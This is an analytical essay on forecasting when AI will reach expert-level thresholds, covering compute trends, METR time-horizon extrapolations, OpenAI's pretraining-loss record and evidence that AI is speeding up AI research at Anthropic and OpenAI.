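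A low score today is also poor evidence that a gap will last. In 2013, one of the best Go programs needed a four-stone head start to beat a former Japanese champion. Three years later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a head start. On the first version of the ARC test, GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024, and an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent that December, after training partly on the test's public examples. The test's designers then wrote two new versions, and leading models at first scored near zero on each. Developers can close a gap quickly once they have a way to measure it, but people have kept finding new gaps, and no single test can show that none are left.

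AI has improved fastest at tasks where it can try millions of times and find out at once whether it succeeded, so those gains are a poor guide to how well it will do in medicine or diplomacy. Nobody can rerun a peace negotiation to see whether another offer would have worked. But no doctor sees a million patients either, so AI might still pass the best people in these fields if it learned as much from each case as they do. Today's models generally need far more evidence than people do to reach expert level.

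Patel expects AI to go from superhuman mathematics to being the best in every field by 2030 because he thinks automated AI researchers will find the missing learning methods. If he is right, even wide gaps could close within a year or two of AI taking over AI research. If better learning instead depends on many slow, expensive experiments, AI could remain far ahead of every mathematician but behind the best surgeons for a long time.

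## Forecasting from trends in computing power and test scores

The simplest way to forecast when AI will cross a threshold is to fit a curve to past progress and extend it until it reaches a chosen level. If a score has risen by 10 points a year and now stands at 70, a straight line reaches 100 in three years. This method requires no theory of how AI learns, but the forecaster has to choose what to measure, which curve to fit and what level to treat as the threshold. Each choice can move the date by years.

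### Effective compute

Developers train AI with more computing power every year, and better algorithms let them get more out of it. *Effective compute* puts both kinds of progress on one scale, so an algorithm that gets the same result from a third of the computing power counts as a tripling. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly rates:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25.$$

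For six decades, the computing power a dollar buys has multiplied by about 1.5 each year. Spending on hardware has multiplied by about 2.5 each year over the past decade. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same result by a factor of 3 each year. Researchers estimated this factor from the computing power needed each year to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and they found similar gains for language models.

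Genewein and colleagues round the product down to 10 a year, which gives a thousandfold increase by about the end of the decade and a ten-billionfold increase over ten years. Their paper also cites a newer estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would raise the unrounded product to 22.5 a year. The difference compounds, so after three years the higher estimate would give eight times the increase of the lower one.

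It is much less clear how effective compute turns into ability. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI gains one step in ability a year if each equal step takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, but its ability grows tenfold a year if ability is proportional to effective compute. Even knowing exactly how much computing power companies will have in 2030 wouldn't be enough to predict what their models will be able to do, so most forecasters also extend trends in test scores.

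### The time-horizon trend

Forecasters have extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds in half of its attempts, more often than any other score. Kwa and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised the analysis with more models and longer tasks, and estimated that the horizon had doubled about every four months since 2024.

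Progress soon outpaced the slower 2019–2025 trend. Early in 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and a METR researcher recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. METR then added much longer tasks to its tests and published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is three doublings above five hours and at least twice what the 2019–2025 trend implied.

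The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Claude Mythos Preview passed 16 hours in results published in May 2026. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. At four months each, seven doublings take 28 months and end in September 2028. At seven months each, they take 49 months and end in June 2030.

Errors in the horizons themselves matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which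 is more worrying because it could bias the doubling time itself.

Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed that range in 2023 and 2024, so some of their apparent progress in those years took little improvement in ability. This doesn't explain the recent doublings, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises almost linearly with that logarithm.

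The data can't show whether growth in the horizons will level off. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR didn't fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a sound reason not to publish an estimate, but a ceiling may still exist.

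Others expect the curve to bend upwards. Todd reports a common argument for this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which is that an AI able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months too. A reader replied that junior programmers who get good at projects lasting weeks are not automatically as good as senior ones at running projects that last years. This seems right about people, who need to learn different skills for the longer projects. It is hard to know whether AI also needs them until it has tried many such projects.

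### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI tested for acceleration in April 2026 using four measures: its capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and the index based on WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each. The plainest was a straight line, and the most dramatic was a hyperbola,

$$y = a + \frac{b}{t_0 - t},$$

which shoots up to infinity at the date $t_0$. Another option was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

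A curve with more adjustable parameters will usually fit past data better, even if it predicts badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to only the earlier data and measured how far it missed the later data, mainly over the following six months. It then added one more result to the earlier data and repeated the test. This imitates forecasting and penalises curves that follow every small fluctuation in the earlier data.

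The pair of lines predicted best on the three measures that showed acceleration. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any one measure, several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test doesn't settle whether progress sped up once or keeps speeding up. The difference affects forecast dates. Suppose an index has to rise 60 points and gains 15 in the first year. At a constant pace the rise takes four years, but if the yearly gain grows by half each year, it takes about two years and eight months.

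Newer evidence points to faster progress at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own help with the research probably explains most of the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a more mundane explanation. The improvement of OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that of Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. The two companies may have made the same one-time change at different times. If so, the pace at the industry's leading edge has not doubled twice, and there is no reason to expect a third doubling.

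This explanation fits the public scores, though nostalgebraist admits they are sparse and noisy. The explanation would be stronger if OpenAI had shown no further acceleration after 2024.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a record that does show a trend, in a different measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI's progress comes mainly from training better predictors on very large amounts of data, and that developers should therefore track how well their models predict.

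*Pretraining loss*, also known as log-perplexity, measures this before any reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

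$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token and $N$ is the number of tokens. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, and zero if it gives them all a probability of 1.

OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast, which means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before that date and about 17 percent a year after it. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing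 power, would suggest a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing power normally lowers the loss by less than the one before.

In *gw's Shortform*, the blogger gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. In gw's account, the company failed for two years to scale up its pre-training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar description of a model from about March 2026, when the curve bends. Such a delay makes the early slope too shallow and the later one too steep. Spreading the fall evenly over the whole record would correct for this, and gives a little under 0.05 a year. That is still about twice the early rate, but much less than seven times.

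The graph's shape may be partly due to how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss even if ability stays the same, and that the company admits its test sample is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The new tokenization can't explain the bend, which came almost two years after GPT-4o.

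A bigger problem for forecasters is that loss is a poor guide to ability after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, meaning they predict text about equally well. Yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on Epoch's capability index as 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is almost as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The bend has not shown up in capability indices either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested a possible reason in a research note of 5 December, which is that models may differ in how well they use several output tokens together. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports. For now, the loss record is good evidence that pre-training has started to improve again at OpenAI, but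 weak evidence that AI is approaching human experts seven times as fast.

### No one knows which score is high enough

Even a perfectly accurate forecast of test scores gives no date until someone chooses the score that AI has to reach, and nobody knows which score corresponds to any of the thresholds. The AI Futures Project makes this criticism of its own earlier method, which used time horizons to predict when an *automated coder* would arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say the method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They also found that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will curve upwards, which can lead to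 vastly different dates.

Take the horizon as 40 hours in November 2026. The table shows when it would reach four levels that a forecaster could reasonably choose.

| Level | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |
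| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.0 | Early 2030 | Spring 2033 |

The dates run from 2027 to 2033, and none of the levels is clearly the right one for replacing a programmer, let alone for outperforming the best person in every field. The collective threshold is even harder to convert into hours. METR explains that a thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. So multiplying the number of experts in a research field by the hours they work doesn't give a time horizon an AI would have to reach.

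Forecasters also have to choose what success rate to require. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks half the time but only one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. If METR's fitted curve for the model held for very short tasks, the model would reach 95 percent reliability only on tasks of about three minutes. An employer who can easily check the work may accept 50 percent, but a hospital would not.

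*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, the horizons Naam converted from capability-index scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, AI performance on real work would lag test performance by about a year and a half if both improved at the same rate. Naam thinks the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October.

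The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Staff sometimes make requests that are impossible or too vague to fulfill well. If more than a fifth of their requests are like that, no model can reach 80 percent success, however short the task. Still, ordinary work is full of vague requests, and an AI that replaced experts would have to deal with them.

METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgment, and the results support part of Naam's case. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who applies the 40-hour figure to every field assumes that these skills will follow the same curve as programming.

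### What could slow the trend

All these forecasts assume that whatever drove past progress will continue. About 45 percent of the doublings in effective compute come from better algorithms, 38 percent from rising spending and 17 percent from cheaper computing.

Spending can't grow at this rate for long. A budget of $100 billion that grows 2.5 times a year passes $1.5 trillion in three years and nearly reaches $10 trillion in five, about a third of what the US economy produces in a year. Investors may also become less willing to fund this growth, as the fall in AI shares in late 2026 suggests.

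Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money, but they don't reduce the computing power companies already have. If companies cut their orders now, most of the effect on their computing power would come in a year or two, so the fall in share prices matters more for a forecast of 2029 than for one of 2027.

Companies can also buy hardware with their revenue. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8 times in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since its revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If both kept up those rates, the total could not grow faster than about tenfold a year.

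A shortage of chips slows the growth of computing power even if spending continues to rise. The price of renting AI computing power normally falls by about 30 percent a year, but Todd found that it had risen by 30 percent in four months. A shortage of memory chips can also hold up a data centre, because its processors are useless without them. High prices are a sign of strong demand, which encourages manufacturers to build more factories, but until those open, each dollar buys less computing power.

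Electricity could become a limit for the same reason. If chips do 1.5 times as much computing per watt each year, power use has to grow as fast as spending. A company that uses one gigawatt today, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need almost 16 in three years. Genewein and colleagues think investment in power and gigawatt-scale data centres makes a thousandfold rise in effective compute by the end of the decade credible, but they also think current methods may reach their limits by then. They think developers may get around a shortage of good training data fairly smoothly by having AI generate its own through practice in simulations and the real world. This should work best in mathematics and programming, so a data shortage could slow progress in law or medicine while hardly affecting those two subjects.

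Reinforcement learning has also given the trend a boost that may not last. If a company raises reinforcement learning's share of its training compute from 1 percent to 50 percent, it increases that compute fiftyfold without buying more chips, but it can then at most double the share. Some observers therefore expected time horizons to go back to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. There is no sign of this yet in METR's latest estimate, a doubling time of 3.6 months.

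Companies might also slow down on purpose. Pachocki suggests that they agree on limits to pretraining loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. A company that stopped at an agreed loss could still make its models much more capable, and could use the pause to find better ways to train the next one.

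Better algorithms are the main reason to think the trend could survive these limits, but to replace lost spending they would have to improve faster than they do now. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, and a thousandfold increase would take 4.6 years instead of 2.9. Keeping the original pace would require algorithms to improve 7.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold. If the newer estimate of 6-fold is right, algorithms already contribute that much to today's trend, and growth in effective compute would still drop from 22.5-fold to 9-fold a year. Pachocki thinks a burst of algorithmic improvements could come as early as 2027, with AI doing part of the work. But researchers have to test new algorithms on the same scarce chips, so a shortage of computing power would probably slow progress on algorithms too.

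## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

A straight-line forecast extends AI's past pace of improvement into the future. If AI now does part of the research that produces better AI, each new model can raise that pace, and the forecast dates will be too late.

Forecasters want to know the *research speed-up*, which is how many times faster AI progress is than in an earlier reference period. They can easily count it twice. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months already reflects whatever help AI gave over the past year, so only further help would make the forecast dates earlier than that trend implies.

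### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up by sending in a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

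The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is that progress is about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3. This estimate also draws on evidence METR couldn't publish, and it applies only to well-specified tasks.

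The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 depends on METR's way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores may be the better guide to real ability. The 1.4 estimate is probably safer for forecasting when any company will cross a threshold, since part of Anthropic's gain may have come from catching up with changes OpenAI had made earlier, as nostalgebraist suggested.

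The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a blogger redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump fits the scores well if the slope after it is also 1.63 times as steep as before. The jump came with Mythos, a line of models that may be larger than Anthropic's earlier ones. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that such a jump is temporary, because growth in computing power would return to its usual trend afterwards. However, METR saw the training compute figures and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against compute as a full explanation.

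Mowshowitz points out that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that they make it very hard to argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Someone could still argue this from the released models alone. Many people who follow AI closely had expected a lower result. Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

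### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the present acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, then AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and everything else about 0.2, so the rate without AI's help would be around 1.2 times the earlier one.

This guess is much less certain than the measurement of 1.9. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. METR also couldn't compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company whose researchers worked without AI. And AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". If the guess is right, most of the speed-up so far has come from AI helping people do research.

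Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up its competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, other key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they could show directly how much faster Anthropic's researchers are finding improvements.

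Publishing everything might not settle the question either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Publication would at least let outsiders disagree with METR for good reasons. They now have to rely on its judgment, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

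*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding may matter more for forecasts than the 80 percent figure, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it, so forecasters can't see which bottlenecks METR considered or judge how hard it looked for them.

### Anthropic's own threshold

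Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have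 been more informative than "less than two".

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial when the best available estimate could easily be off by half. A fixed threshold still turns it into a yes or a no, and the company that has to act on the answer also calculates the estimate.

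By early November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had met the threshold.

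Anthropic's announcement is therefore partly a forecast, by people who have seen all the redacted evidence, rather than a second measurement that confirms METR's. Companies about to sell shares have an incentive to sound impressive, but they can also get into serious legal trouble for misleading investors.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than that, Cotra argues, because their work is only one of the things that progress depends on. Let $g$ be the overall speed-up and $s$ the share of normal growth in effective compute that comes from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve $a$ times as fast, where

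$$a = \frac{g - (1 - s)}{s}.$$

Growth rates from Genewein and colleagues imply that algorithms' share of overall progress, $s$, is about 0.45, so doubling the rate of overall progress requires algorithms to improve 3.2 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple economic model gives the two equal weight, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour if the computing power for experiments stays the same. To make discovery $a$ times faster, researchers would have to get $a^2$ times as much done, which is 4 to 9 times as much for a speedup of 2 to 3 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

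Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain but notes that it fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12. This agreement only weakly supports either number, because the formula's result depends heavily on its inputs. With METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 for $g$, it gives a labour speed-up of only about 3.5.

### Why self-reports can mislead

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

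The best evidence against taking such answers literally is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. The Complex Systems podcast episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* covers its results. Sixteen expert programmers worked on tasks from major open-source projects, using AI tools for some and not for others. Forecasts had put the gain from AI at 24 to 40 percent. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

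People may judge their speed by how hard the work feels, and watching an agent type is less tiring than typing. They may also forget the time they spent waiting for answers and correcting them.

The trial tested tools from the first half of 2025, so it can't show whether AI slows programmers down today. METR began a larger trial that August with newer tools, but it could not get reliable results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it had no good way to time people who ran several agents at once. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The larger trial therefore missed many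 of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so its estimate of the speedup is probably too low.

Surveys can also mislead when the question is ambiguous. "Four times as productive" could mean writing four times as much code, finishing a project in a quarter of the time, or matching a team four times the size. These imply different speed-ups, because a team four times the size rarely finishes a project in a quarter of the time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says Anthropic should define precisely what it means and, ideally, have a third party run the survey.

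When Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, it relied partly on another staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence.

In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If the alternative was to have no agents at all, the median respondent valued six people with agents about as much as ten without, which implies a gain of about 1.7 times per person. This is far below the multiples of 4 and 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The trade was hypothetical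 and people dislike losing colleagues, so 1.7 may be too low, but people may well think harder when asked what they would give up than when asked only to name a multiple.

### How much of the work AI does

Both companies also track what their agents get done, without relying on staff to estimate their own speed.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
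| OpenAI: four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic: research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

OpenAI's hours are the time a person would need, and its percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. The mix of tasks changed during the year, which could explain part of the rise. Suppose agents succeed on 70 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks grows from 20 to 60 percent, the overall success rate rises from 22 to 46 percent, even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI's agents almost certainly did improve, since it released much stronger models in that time, but the figures don't show how much of the rise came from better agents and how much from better delegation.

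An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code to serve models to users. If every project needs some complex serving code, people will still have to write much of it, however well agents monitor training runs.

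In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents still failed, or needed help, on about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A system can meet OpenAI's definition and still struggle with most of these shorter tasks, but an employer would expect better from a human intern.

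Anthropic's measure is broader. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4 AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Tasks that would take people longer count for more. By August AI was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work, but none had reached AL5.

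Claude therefore graded much of its own role, so the ratings should be treated with caution even if Anthropic has checked some of them. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months may also overstate the underlying change. If Claude's share of many tasks rose from slightly under half to slightly over half, all those tasks could move up to "led" at about the same time.

### More AI does not mean equally more progress

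In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what the eightfold rise implies for research. He found that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents more than double researchers' speed in every standard economic model he used. But AI may use more lines to do the same job, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

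Some of the extra work is also work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would not have paid anyone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of saved labour exaggerates their value.

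At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, an elevenfold increase. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at public prices. These figures measure how much AI OpenAI uses, and they would be the same if half the output were useless. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of AI use, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

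One of those bottlenecks is the time people need to check the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. As with software releases, faster coding helps only modestly if the other steps take as long as before. Anthropic now has Claude check code before it is merged, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Computing power is another constraint, since an agent that writes a hundred experiments in an afternoon still has to wait for chips to run them.

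AI probably helps least with choosing what to try. OpenAI's researchers complained of agents' poor judgment and "AI slop", and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. These are only a few people's recollections about two models, but they suggest that the human lead in ideas is shrinking.

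### Well-specified tasks and everything else

METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from benchmarks, which mostly have clear goals and checkable answers. Anthropic's tests suggest that AI has advanced much faster on such tasks than on those that depend on judgment. The company regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

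Anthropic tested models' judgment on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction. Each model said what it would have done next, and another Claude, which knew how the session turned out, chose between the model's proposal and what the researcher did. It preferred the proposal from the best model of November 2025 in 51 percent of cases, and the one from Mythos Preview in 64 percent. These percentages don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers did badly. With only 129 cases, each percentage could also be off by about 8 points either way.

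Even a very strong result on a clear goal may not carry over to a slightly different one. In another experiment, Claude agents looked for ways that a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000. But their result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which are the ones people would need to supervise.

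Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at that. This argument is reasonable for AI research but weaker for other fields. Suppose that at the old pace AI would match the best programmers in two years and the best lawyers in six. If only progress in programming speeds up by 1.9 times, AI matches the programmers in about a year but still needs six years to match the lawyers, so the date for the best-in-every-field threshold does not move. It moves only if faster AI research also produces models that learn law faster.

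METR also notes that Anthropic's best models are nearing the maximum score on its benchmarks, which could hide recent progress, so the 1.9 figure could be too high or too low.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to release. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If these evaluators repeat METR's measurement every few months, they could find out whether the speed-up is still growing, which a single estimate can't show and forecasters need to know before projecting the trend forward.

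## Models of AI improving AI, and the dates they give

A single measurement of the research speed-up can't show how it will change. Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. The forecasts that point to 2027 come largely from models of how these two effects balance.

### When progress accelerates, holds steady or fades

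A company with a fixed number of chips could let AI do all its research. When the AI finds an improvement, such as a training method that gets more out of the same chips, the company uses it to train a better AI, which does research faster. But the next improvement takes more work, because the AI will have found the easiest ones first.

Suppose the company continues until its research runs twice as fast as at the start, and then tries to double the speed again. It now gets twice as much done each day, so if the second doubling takes less than twice as much work as the first, it will finish sooner and progress accelerates. If it takes exactly twice as much, the two doublings last equally long. If it takes more, progress slows down.

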